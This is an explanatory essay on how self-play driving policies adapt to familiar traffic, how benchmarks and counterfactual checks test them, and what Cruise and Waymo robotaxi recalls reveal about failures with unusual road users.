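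The self-play policy learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Its reward depended only on whether a vehicle reached its goal, collided or left the road. Training ran for 10¹¹ steps of a tenth of a second, counting each vehicle separately. This amounts to more than 300 years of driving and took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

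The table gives the Interactive1k scores of this policy and three others. PDM is the hand-written planner that cannot change lanes. IDM and SMART appear twice because each can control either the ego vehicle or the traffic.

| Traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.53 | 29.06 | 20.52 | 33.29 |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 33.98 | 19.62 | 34.86 |
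| Normal | 54.05 | 29.55 | 19.24 | 33.20 |
| Mixture of styles | 51.46 | 24.55 | 16.37 | 29.51 |
| SMART | 48.50 | 30.43 | 15.70 | 36.20 |
| IDM | 46.69 | 23.99 | 15.05 | 27.72 |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 16.54 | 12.44 | 21.49 |
| Log replay | 38.81 | 20.60 | 12.13 | 37.65 |

The self-play policy did best among its own copies and lost about a third of its score in log replay. It scored lower against cautious drivers than against IDM, even though the cautious drivers were also trained by self-play in the same simulator. Despite its dependence on familiar traffic, it was still the best of the four in every row for these difficult scenes. On Random1k, where most driving is routine, PDM beat it in all eight settings.

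### How much of the drop comes from harder traffic?

The policy may have adapted to copies of itself, but IDM traffic may also be harder for any policy. An IDM car does nothing to avoid a vehicle that crosses its path, so the ego vehicle has to do all the avoiding.

The other planners, none of which trained in self-play traffic, also scored lower against IDM than against the self-play copies. PDM fell from 29.06 to 23.99, IDM from 20.52 to 15.05 and SMART from 33.29 to 27.72. Familiarity cannot explain these drops, so some of the self-play policy's drop must also come from IDM traffic being harder.

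How much of the self-play policy's loss harder traffic leaves unexplained depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. The self-play policy lost 12.8 points and the others lost between 5.1 and 5.6, so harder traffic might not explain about 7 points of its loss. But it lost 22% of its starting score, which falls between the 17% lost by PDM and SMART and the 27% lost by IDM. The scores therefore can't establish that the policy overfitted to copies of itself.

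When the traffic changed from self-play copies to log replay of recorded cars, three of the planners lost between 29% and 41% of their score, but SMART's score rose from 33.29 to 37.65. One possible reason is that SMART learned from human recordings, so this traffic was the closest to its training. Another is that replayed cars move as they did around the original driver, so they fit best around a car that drives as that driver did, and SMART is the planner that imitates such drivers.

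The collision rates are better evidence that self-play produces a specialist. Distelzweig and colleagues saved copies of the policy throughout training and tested each one on Interactive1k. In traffic of self-play drivers, the policy caused collisions at a rate close to zero at every stage. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. The gap was even larger for a policy whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

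A tenfold difference is much harder to explain by general difficulty than a loss of a fifth of the score. The count also excludes most collisions in which another car rear-ends the ego vehicle, so IDM drivers who fail to brake are not the main explanation. The lack of steady improvement is what we would expect from the narrow street example, since practice among copies of itself gives a policy no experience of drivers who behave differently.

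But SMART, which had never trained by self-play, also caused markedly more collisions in IDM, cautious and mixed traffic than elsewhere, so harder traffic probably explains part of the tenfold difference. A cleaner experiment would train a second policy among IDM cars and test both policies in both kinds of traffic. If each policy crashed rarely in the traffic it trained in and often in the other kind, adaptation to training partners would be the only plausible explanation.

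BehaviorBench does not yet have traffic lights or stop signs, so vehicles must mostly work out among themselves who goes first. Where signs and signals decide this, a policy has less need for conventions shared only with the drivers it trained with, and its performance could differ less between familiar and unfamiliar drivers.

### Why common tests miss the problem

Researchers usually test planners on Val14, a selection of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Dauner and colleagues introduced it in 2023 together with PDM, which won that year's nuPlan planning challenge. PDM works in three steps:

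1. It assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed for the next four seconds.
2. It uses the IDM formula to produce 15 proposals for driving along its lane, each with a different target speed.
3. It scores the proposals for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and carries out the best one.

PDM chooses among 15 variations on following a lane and does not consider how another driver might respond to it. Yet it gets close to a full score on Val14, clearly ahead of several learned planners, including CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Val14 therefore leaves little room for a planner to score higher by negotiating with other drivers. On Interactive1k, PDM scored between 16.54 and 33.98.

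Most tests also use only IDM traffic, which makes a policy trained among IDM cars look better than it is. Even PDM has a small advantage in these tests, since its proposals come from the same formula as the traffic.

Harder scenes alone do not solve this. Test14-Hard takes the 20 scenes of each type in which PDM did worst, so it partly reflects PDM's weaknesses. interPlan's scenes are more varied, covering eight kinds of unusual situation, but its cautious and assertive drivers are still IDM drivers with different constants.

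Policies can also earn nearly the same total score while driving very differently. On interPlan, the self-play policy scored 42.10 and PDM scored 41.68. The self-play policy covered much more of its route, with a progress score of 69.62 against PDM's 44.91, but it did so by driving roughly and often against the permitted direction. It scored 11.25 for comfort and 61.25 for direction, while PDM scored 93.75 and 100.

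Success rates have a similar weakness. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* that a policy can sometimes succeed in every trial by waiting instead of negotiating. They study vehicles that cooperate as a team, but the point also applies to the narrow street. A car that always waits there never crashes in either town, and it passes any test that gives the other car enough time to go first.

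### Training among more varied drivers

The obvious remedy is to make the training partners less alike. GigaFlow, the self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, does this with reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, every car receives its own random set of reward weights, which the network takes as an additional input. One network learns a range of driving styles this way, and each car trains among drivers with different priorities.

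Distelzweig and colleagues used the same method to create their aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, defining each driver by ten numbers. One is the base penalty for a collision, which varies between 0 and 3 in training. It is 0.2 for the aggressive driver, which may arrive at its goal at up to 30 m/s, and 3 for the cautious driver, which may arrive at no more than 5 m/s.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, report that GigaFlow's policy drove more than 1.6 billion km in training. It then achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks without human data or further training on those benchmarks. This is strong evidence that self-play can produce a policy that works outside the simulator it trained in. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the approach highly effective but name two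 drawbacks. The training took ten days, and its designers had to choose a good range for the reward weights instead of a good reward.

Varied rewards do not necessarily produce varied conventions. In the narrow street, a downhill driver in an uphill-first population knows that the other car will go. Waiting earns 1, while going causes a collision and earns −10, or 0 for a driver with no collision penalty. Every driver therefore waits, whatever their penalty, and the convention survives. Reward conditioning is more likely to help with matters of degree, such as how much room another driver leaves or how late they brake. It also produces only drivers who are good at maximizing their reward, which leaves out distracted drivers, such as someone looking at a phone.

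Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, published in October, try to direct the variety towards the policy's weak points. Half of the cars in each training episode drive normally. The other half are probing cars, which earn an extra reward for confusing their neighbours. To measure confusion, the method runs a neighbour's network five times with random parts switched off and checks how much the five outputs disagree, both about the best action and about how good the situation is. If U_j(t) is the resulting uncertainty of neighbour j at time t, a probing car's extra reward is

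R = (1/3) · Σ [U_j(t) − U_j(t − 1)]

with the sum running over its three nearest neighbours. If their uncertainty changes by +0.30, 0 and −0.06, the reward is 0.08. Because the formula uses the change in uncertainty, a probing car earns nothing by staying next to a driver who is already confused. As the normal cars learn to handle one trick, the probing cars have to find another. In the test, every car drives normally.

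The uncertainty measure picks out difficult situations. Marvi and colleagues divided about 113,000 drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The policy failed in 1.01% of the drives in the lowest group and 14.96% of those in the highest.

Their policy scored 99.12% on Val14, compared with 97.97% for ordinary self-play, with no training on nuPlan. This can't be compared directly with the 67.24 that BehaviorBench gives for its own self-play policy on Val14, because the two numbers measure different things. The 99.12% is meant to be the share of drives in log replay in which the car reached its goal without a collision. The 67.24 is nuPlan's own score, which also covers comfort, speed, driving direction and time to collision, in traffic that reacts to the car. BehaviorBench's policy scored 99.11 for progress and 91.46 for avoiding collisions. Its total is low largely because it scored 39.18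 for comfort and 62.52 for time to collision. The two policies may well be about equally good at reaching their goals.

The 99.12% score also conflicts with the 9.53% collision rate in the same results. If both figures cover the same drives, at most 90.47% of those drives could have been collision-free. Marvi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the score is not a reliable estimate of how often the car arrived safely.

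The comparison with ordinary self-play may still be informative, since both policies went through the same test. The new policy did better because it reached its goal more often and left the road less often, but it was no better at avoiding other cars. On Val14, the collision rate was 9.53% with probing cars in training and 9.61% without them, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On another set of recordings, Argoverse 2, it was 9.84% with them and 9.66% without. Both tests used new maps as well as new drivers, so the gain may have more to do with unfamiliar roads than with unfamiliar behaviour.

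Marvi and colleagues also tried a small version of GigaFlow's reward conditioning, with three weights. It did worse than ordinary self-play, scoring 94.70% against 99.29% on Waymo scenes and 91.82% against 97.97% on Val14. They argue that having to learn many styles makes a network drive worse. Each of their training runs took only about nine hours on a single graphics processor, so the result is weak evidence about GigaFlow itself, but it suggests that varied rewards help only with far more training.

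### Adding a planner that does not learn

Another response is to leave the self-play policy as it is and use it only when necessary. Distelzweig and colleagues do this in a hybrid called PDM+PPO. PDM drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals scores above zero. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The hybrid then simulates the actions the policy ranks highest for one second each, assuming the other vehicles keep their current speed, and carries out the one that scores best.

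On Random1k, the hybrid beat both of its components in all eight kinds of traffic. On Interactive1k, it scored 59.37 among the self-play copies, 48.49 against IDM and 41.66 in log replay. The last two scores were only two or three points higher than those of the self-play policy alone. Changing the traffic from self-play copies to IDM lowered the hybrid's score by 18%, compared with 17% for PDM and 22% for the self-play policy. The hybrid is a better driver overall, but it is not much less sensitive to which drivers it shares the road with. Its one-second simulations don't include other drivers' reactions either.

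A stronger case for a component that does not learn comes from an experiment that changed the road. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, trained policies at a junction without traffic lights and tested them, without further training, on joining a motorway. They compared three designs:

- a PPO policy that controlled acceleration and steering directly
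- a model predictive controller, which uses equations of motion to plan the next 1.6 seconds along a given path, carries out the first step and then plans again
- a combination in which a PPO policy chose only the target speed and the controller did the rest.

At the junction, the combination succeeded in 81.6% of 3,000 drives, the controller alone in 76.6% and the PPO policy alone in 70.2%. At the motorway entrance, the PPO policy alone failed in all 3,000 drives, leaving the road within the first few steps even when there was only one other vehicle. The combination and the controller alone both succeeded in every drive in light and moderate traffic.

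The car left the road before it had to deal with any unfamiliar drivers, so they did not cause this total failure. The policy had learned steering commands that suited the junction. The controller, by contrast, calculates the steering from the path it receives, so a new road layout makes little difference to it.

In dense traffic at the motorway entrance, the controller alone succeeded in 87.8% of drives and the combination in only 83.3%, although the combination had done better at the junction. The speeds that the policy had learned to choose among crossing cars now raised the collision rate from 12.2% to 16.7%. The road and the traffic changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it shows that a learned policy can make a car drive worse in unfamiliar surroundings even when the controller keeps it on the road.

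### Self-play for a new city

If a policy adapts to the environment it trains in, one could choose that environment to match the place where the car will drive. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, do this with a method called NOMAD. It starts from a policy that imitates drivers in one city and continues with self-play on the map of another. Apart from the map, it needs only general information such as speed limits and traffic density. Training maximises

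J(π) = J_PPO(π) − λ · D(π⁰ ‖ π)

where J_PPO is the usual self-play objective, π⁰ is the original imitation policy and D measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The penalty is largest when the new policy stops doing things that the imitation policy considered likely, so it keeps human habits unless the new city gives it a reason to drop them.

A policy that had learned from drivers in Boston reached its goal in 42% of test scenes in Singapore. After self-play on the Singapore map, the success rate was over 90%. Imitating Singapore drivers from 3,200 recorded scenes gave a success rate of only 55%. Self-play on Boston maps helped much less than self-play on Singapore maps, so the improvement depended on practicing in the city where the policy was tested.

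Copies of the trained policy drove every car in these tests, so Wang and colleagues ran two further checks. In log replay, where the other cars follow recordings, the success rate fell but stayed well above the original policy's. They attribute the fall to the loss of conventions that the copies shared. For example, a merge that depends on another car making room can fail when that car is following a recording.

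For the other check, they trained five policies separately, each with different random numbers, and let every policy drive among copies of every other. The policies did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. At the stage of training when success in Singapore was highest, the success rate was 94.3% in both cases, and the results for Boston and Pittsburgh were similar. If self-play had settled on conventions by chance, as in the narrow street, the policies should have done worse with each other.

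This result is a counterexample to the claim that self-play always produces private conventions. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a common starting point, since all five policies began with the habits of human drivers and the penalty kept them close to those habits. In the narrow street, a population that starts with uphill drivers slightly more willing to go will settle on "uphill goes first" every time. But pairing policies with the same background is not a very demanding test of how they handle unfamiliar drivers. The scenes also had a median of only three vehicles at the start, so there were few chances for different conventions to matter.

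The reasons for failure also call for caution, because most of NOMAD's improvement over the original Boston policy in Singapore came from learning the roads. The share of drives that failed with the car off the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while the share that failed with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

NOMAD clearly does learn which side of the road to drive on. In one test scene, a policy trained on Singapore's left-hand traffic drifted into the oncoming lane in Boston and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After self-play on the Boston map, it kept to the right. The map contains this rule because each lane has a direction, but it doesn't contain informal customs, such as whether drivers in Boston let a merging car in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

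## What has gone wrong on public roads when other road users did something unusual?

Robotaxis encounter tow trucks, school buses and traffic police every day, and no map records how these road users behave. Companies have had to explain some of the resulting failures publicly.

These cases are imperfect tests of learned policies because a robotaxi's software combines neural networks with rules that engineers wrote, and public records rarely show which part failed. When a company recalls such software in the United States, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left it blank for a recall in 2023, and Alphabet's Waymo did the same for one in 2025. Both companies described the defects elsewhere on the form, but without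 distinguishing learned from hand-written parts.

### Two vehicles that did not move as predicted

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, which means that it had two sections joined by a flexible link. Cruise's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), has three stages:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both sections.
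2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid its front section.
3. The bus slowed down. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

The software evidently gave more weight to its estimate of the hidden section's movement than to the section directly ahead, which was slowing. In a hypothetical case, a car is following 8 m behind a bus, both at 8 m/s, when the bus starts braking at 2 m/s². If the car can brake at 4 m/s², it can start braking up to two seconds after the bus and still avoid a collision. If the software takes three seconds to detect the braking, the car will already have hit the bus.

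Cruise had released the faulty software on 12 January 2023. It installed an update on all affected vehicles two days after the collision and recalled 300 systems. It reported no other collisions from the fault, but did not explain how the update changed the predictions.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within a few minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards. Silicon UK's *Waymo Recalls Hundreds Of Vehicles Over Software Error* describes it as angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The cars had no passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

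Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to mispredict the pickup's motion. The company did not say what motion the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would go roughly where it was pointing, but the pickup went wherever the tow truck pulled it. Pickups and tow trucks are both common, so the software probably failed on a new combination of familiar elements.

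The second collision makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke. It also illustrates how one car in a fleet can repeat a mistake that another has just made, because they all run the same software. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024, according to Future Transport-News' *Waymo voluntarily recalls outdated software*.

### School buses and the wrong priority

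In September 2025, Waymo cars that had slowed or stopped for a school bus began to drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

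The feature had existed before the August release without producing this behaviour, so the violations would not have happened with the old predictions. They also would not have happened if the cars had always put the duty to wait first. The case therefore involves both a wrong prediction and a wrong rule. Waymo changed the rule so that a car no longer puts getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus with its signals on. The company did not say whether it also changed the predictions.

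Waymo installed this update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. At the time of the recall, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The update does not seem to have ended the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software. Those five are weak evidence, because some cars did not receive the update until later that month. Stronger evidence came the following year. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the remedy was complete.

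Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can break the law without getting a citation. The first known incident, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

### When the car asks for help

In at least one of the later incidents, the car first stopped correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No",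 and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

This was an operational failure, since a person gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. The software also contributed, because it required a person's input and then relied on the answer. Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the answer came, and another followed the Waymo car past it. It is not known whether this traffic influenced the assistant or made the software less certain. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

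During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these numbers are less reliable than those in the recall reports. The cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first. Neither article establishes whether the cars failed to interpret the other drivers' behaviour or stopped for some other reason.

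### Police who overrule the normal traffic

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026 concerning police officers and closed roads. The better documented incident happened on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the company's report, as summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

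Cruise's software had assumed too much about something it could no longer detect. Waymo's car made roughly the opposite mistake by acting as if the officer's instruction no longer applied once the officer was gone. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system did not remember the gesture, but it may have remembered it and followed a wrong rule about how long the instruction applied. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

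The other recall, which concerns closed freeway lanes, followed an encounter in California with a traffic break, or rolling roadblock. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes this as a police car weaving slowly across all lanes with its lights on. Police do this to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Human drivers may never have seen one either, but most would guess that they should stay behind. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

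The public accounts of this incident do not explain what the software predicted the police car would do. It may have treated the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. It could then have predicted every movement correctly without identifying the purpose of the manoeuvre, and better motion prediction alone would not correct that mistake.

Most of the incidents behind this recall involved closed lanes rather than a moving police car. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company was still working on a fix at the end of November.

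Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles that summer for entering freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That wording leaves open how often the fault lay in the car's priorities and how often in its perception. Waymo began updating its software in June and resumed freeway service over the summer, but more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn.

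### Replacing the human driver in past crashes

Recalls show where an automated system did worse than a competent person would have. Waymo has also looked for cases in which its system would have done better, by simulating it in crashes that human drivers had. The best-known study of this kind, published by Scanlon and colleagues in 2021, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Each simulation replaced one driver with Waymo's system to test whether the crash would still have happened.

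In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe, and did not change the other three.

The perfect result in the first group is less impressive than it sounds, because if a driver caused a crash by running a red light, any replacement that stops at red lights would probably have prevented it. The second group is a better test because the system had to respond to another person's dangerous behaviour.

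But even there, the sample makes human drivers look worse than they are. It includes only fatal crashes, so it leaves out the situations in which a driver prevented a death by braking or swerving in time. The system's 32 successes out of 39 should therefore be compared with an estimate of how often an attentive person would have escaped from the same situations, not with a human success rate of zero.

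The study also leaves out crashes that only an automated system would cause, because it uses only fatal crashes of human-driven cars. It would not include a robotaxi hitting a towed pickup because it misjudged where the pickup was going. No one can observe what the other driver would have done if the Waymo system had been driving, a limit that all simulated counterfactuals share. Waymo also built the system, ran the study, and has a commercial interest in a good result. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check them without access to the software.

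Counting actual crashes avoids part of this problem because the count includes crashes caused by the system's own mistakes. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This figure also comes from the company, and it depends on choosing a comparison group of human drivers who face similar roads and conditions.

Waymo used a counterfactual again after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at a significantly higher speed.

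This may well be true, but it depends on what counts as the same situation. If the imagined driver also arrives at 17 mph, the comparison tests only how quickly each driver brakes, not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside double-parked cars at a school.

If the car had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the place of impact. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). HeadTopics reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

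## How can a policy be tested by changing what the other drivers do?

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation, replacing one human driver with its own system and keeping the other road users. Changing the drivers around a fixed policy is a better way to test how it handles unfamiliar traffic.

### A check before the policy drives

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, turned this experiment into a check that takes place before a learned policy gets control of the car. Counterfactual policy evaluation (CPE) has six steps:

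1. Copy the current traffic situation.
2. In the copy, replace the policy of one nearby vehicle with a fixed behaviour that ignores its surroundings, such as constant braking.
3. Simulate the copy a short way into the future, with the learned policy driving the ego vehicle, and record whether there is a collision.
4. Do the same for every nearby vehicle and every replacement behaviour.
5. Average the results.
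6. Let the learned policy drive if the average is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, a simpler fallback policy drives.

The replacement does not react to its surroundings, so that the test isolates the learned policy's response. If the replaced car could brake for the ego vehicle, a safe outcome might be due to that braking rather than to the policy.

With K nearby vehicles and M replacement behaviours, there are K × M counterfactual worlds. Let I(i, j) be 1 if there is a collision when vehicle j follows replacement i, and 0 otherwise. The collision rate for vehicle j and the overall average are

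P_j = (1/M) · Σᵢ I(i, j)

P_C = (1/K) · Σⱼ P_j

Hart and Knoll use three constant accelerations as replacements, −2, 0 and +2 m/s², so four other vehicles give 12 worlds. Suppose the only collision happens when the car ahead brakes. P_j is then 1/3 for that car and 0 for the other three, so P_C is 1/12, or about 0.083. The fallback drives if the threshold is 0, but the learned policy drives if it is 0.1.

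If the check covered eight vehicles instead of four, the same collision would give 1/24, or about 0.042, although the car ahead would be just as dangerous. Any threshold above 0 therefore becomes more lenient as the check includes more harmless cars. A threshold of 0 avoids this, because one collision in any world is enough to stop the policy.

Hart and Knoll write in one place that the average must be lower than the threshold. No average can be lower than 0, so the learned policy would never drive at their recommended threshold of 0. Only "at or below the threshold" fits their results.

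### The influence heatmap

The same simulations also show which vehicles affect each other. For each vehicle whose policy they replace, Hart and Knoll measure how far every vehicle's states are from those in the unaltered world, averaged over time and over the three replacements. They plot these distances on a coloured grid, with a column for each vehicle whose policy was replaced and a row for each vehicle that might respond.

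The example has five vehicles, four driven by IDM and one by the learned policy. Three of the IDM cars drive in a line, and replacing the policy of one of them strongly affects the car directly behind it. The fourth IDM car has no car ahead of it and does not respond to any replacement. IDM's formula includes only the car in front, so these results are expected and confirm that the heatmap works. The learned policy responds to all four of its neighbours.

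Hart and Knoll take this as a good sign, since a policy that had merely memorised situations might not respond at all. But the heatmap measures only the size of a response, so a policy that swerves towards a braking car gets the same value as one that moves equally far away from it. The policy also takes the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles as input, so its output would probably shift a little whenever any of these changed, whether or not that car mattered.

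### The merging experiment

Hart and Knoll tested CPE in a simulator called BARK. The ego vehicle had to merge into the left lane and arrive there at 5 to 16 m/s, pointing almost straight ahead. The other cars followed MOBIL, a rule-based lane-change model. The ego policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision.

The trained policy performed poorly, reaching the goal in 32% of episodes and colliding in 48%. With CPE at a threshold of 0, the car reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes and had no collisions, and the learned policy drove 76% of the time. Higher thresholds let the learned policy drive more often but led to more collisions and fewer successes.

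These figures are hard to reconcile. Without CPE, 20% of episodes ended with neither a collision nor success, so the car must have run out of time. Almost no episodes with CPE ended this way, even though CPE checks only for collisions and would not stop a policy from driving too slowly in the right lane.

The 76% must be a share of driving time, with control passing back and forth within an episode, unless the 32% comes from different conditions. If the 76% were a share of episodes, the learned policy would have driven those episodes from start to finish. It can succeed in only 32% of all episodes by itself, so even a perfect fallback in the remaining 24% would give a total success rate of at most 56%. If the 32% does come from different conditions, it may describe the policy in training, when it chose its actions partly at random. In the tests with CPE, the policy always took the average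 action.

Hart and Knoll describe the fallback inconsistently, which makes their result hard to interpret. They introduce it as a lane-following model such as IDM, but name MOBIL when they report the results. In BARK's standard merging scenario, according to BARK-ML's *Gym Environments and Agents for Autonomous Driving*, the ego vehicle starts on the right and has its goal in the left lane. An IDM fallback could not make that lane change, so every merge would be due to the learned policy. A MOBIL fallback could change lanes by itself, so the 99.8% may reflect MOBIL more than the learned policy. Running the fallback alone would settle this, but Hart and Knoll do not report such a run.

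The 99.8% success rate also has a smaller problem, because 99.8% of the 250 episodes run for each threshold is 249.5, which isn't a whole number. The absence of collisions is encouraging, but 250 episodes without one are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%.

### What a one-second test can miss

Each counterfactual world runs for only one second. In that time, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² falls 1 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is following 5 m behind another car, both at 10 m/s. If the car ahead brakes at that rate, the gap after one second is still 4 m even if the policy never reacts. CPE records no collision and lets the policy drive, although the cars would collide 2.2 seconds after the braking began if it continued and the policy still didn't react.

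If the check were repeated at every simulation step, 0.2 seconds apart, it would first predict the collision at 1.4 seconds, when the gap is about 3 m and the ego vehicle is closing at 2.8 m/s. The fallback would then have to brake at about 3.3 m/s², roughly twice what Hart and Knoll's IDM settings treat as comfortable. A repeated one-second check is useful for catching danger at the last moment, but it gives little indication of how the policy will cope with a different driver over the next ten seconds. The fallback also has to take over safely. Hart and Knoll assume that it doesn't collide on a single lane, but it may have to take over when the car is halfway between two.

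A longer horizon would make a threshold of 0 very strict. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) examines what would happen if the car ahead braked and the car behind kept accelerating towards it during a reaction delay. The cars would have collided in 14.7% of the car-following moments studied, and in 13.6% of those that looked safe because the cars were more than four seconds from a collision at their current speeds. A check that treated every such case as a failure would take control away from the policy in about one in seven of these moments.

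CPE gives a neighbour who suddenly brakes the same weight as one who continues at constant speed, though the second is usually far more likely. One remedy is to give each replacement a probability. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) suggests a similar change for simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. These simulations can predict what could have happened but not exactly what would have, so a range of outcomes with probabilities is more informative than a single outcome. However, the probabilities have to be estimated, and the estimates may not hold for drivers in an unfamiliar town.

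CPE also changes only one vehicle at a time. A policy may cope with the car ahead braking by moving left, and with the car on the left accelerating by staying behind the car ahead. If both happen together, it may have nowhere to go, and none of the 12 worlds includes that case. Testing every combination of three behaviours for four cars would take 3⁴ = 81 worlds. Hart and Knoll leave replacing several vehicles at once to future work.

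Hart and Knoll acknowledge that a policy that handles all the counterfactual worlds has either met similar situations in training or learned something that generalises. The difference may not matter for deciding what to do in the next second, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the result as evidence about how the policy would drive in a new city.

Despite its name, CPE is a set of interventions rather than a counterfactual method in Pearl's sense, because it imposes a new behaviour and simulates forward without first inferring the hidden factors behind something that happened. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) discusses CPE alongside a stricter method by Oberst and Sontag, which pairs each observed course of events with a counterfactual version so that an expert can check a proposed policy case by case.

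Hart and Knoll also had the advantage of copying a simulated world, so the drivers they did not replace followed their true policies in the copy. On a real road, a car would have to estimate those policies as well.

### Replacing simple drivers with learned ones

Later researchers have used more realistic replacements for the other drivers and much longer simulations, mostly to compare policies before deployment rather than to approve the next second of driving. Even switching between the two oldest traffic models can change a policy's score. *CaRL* (2025) reports nuPlan scores for the same planners in log replay and in IDM traffic, where the other cars react. DiffusionPlanner, which learned from recordings, scored 90 in log replay and 83 in IDM traffic. CaRL's own policy, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 and 90.6.

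*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan with cars controlled by SMART, the model that learned to predict traffic from recordings. An IDM car doesn't respond when another car tries to merge, then brakes too hard if that car merges anyway. A SMART car can respond earlier, and it also changes lanes.

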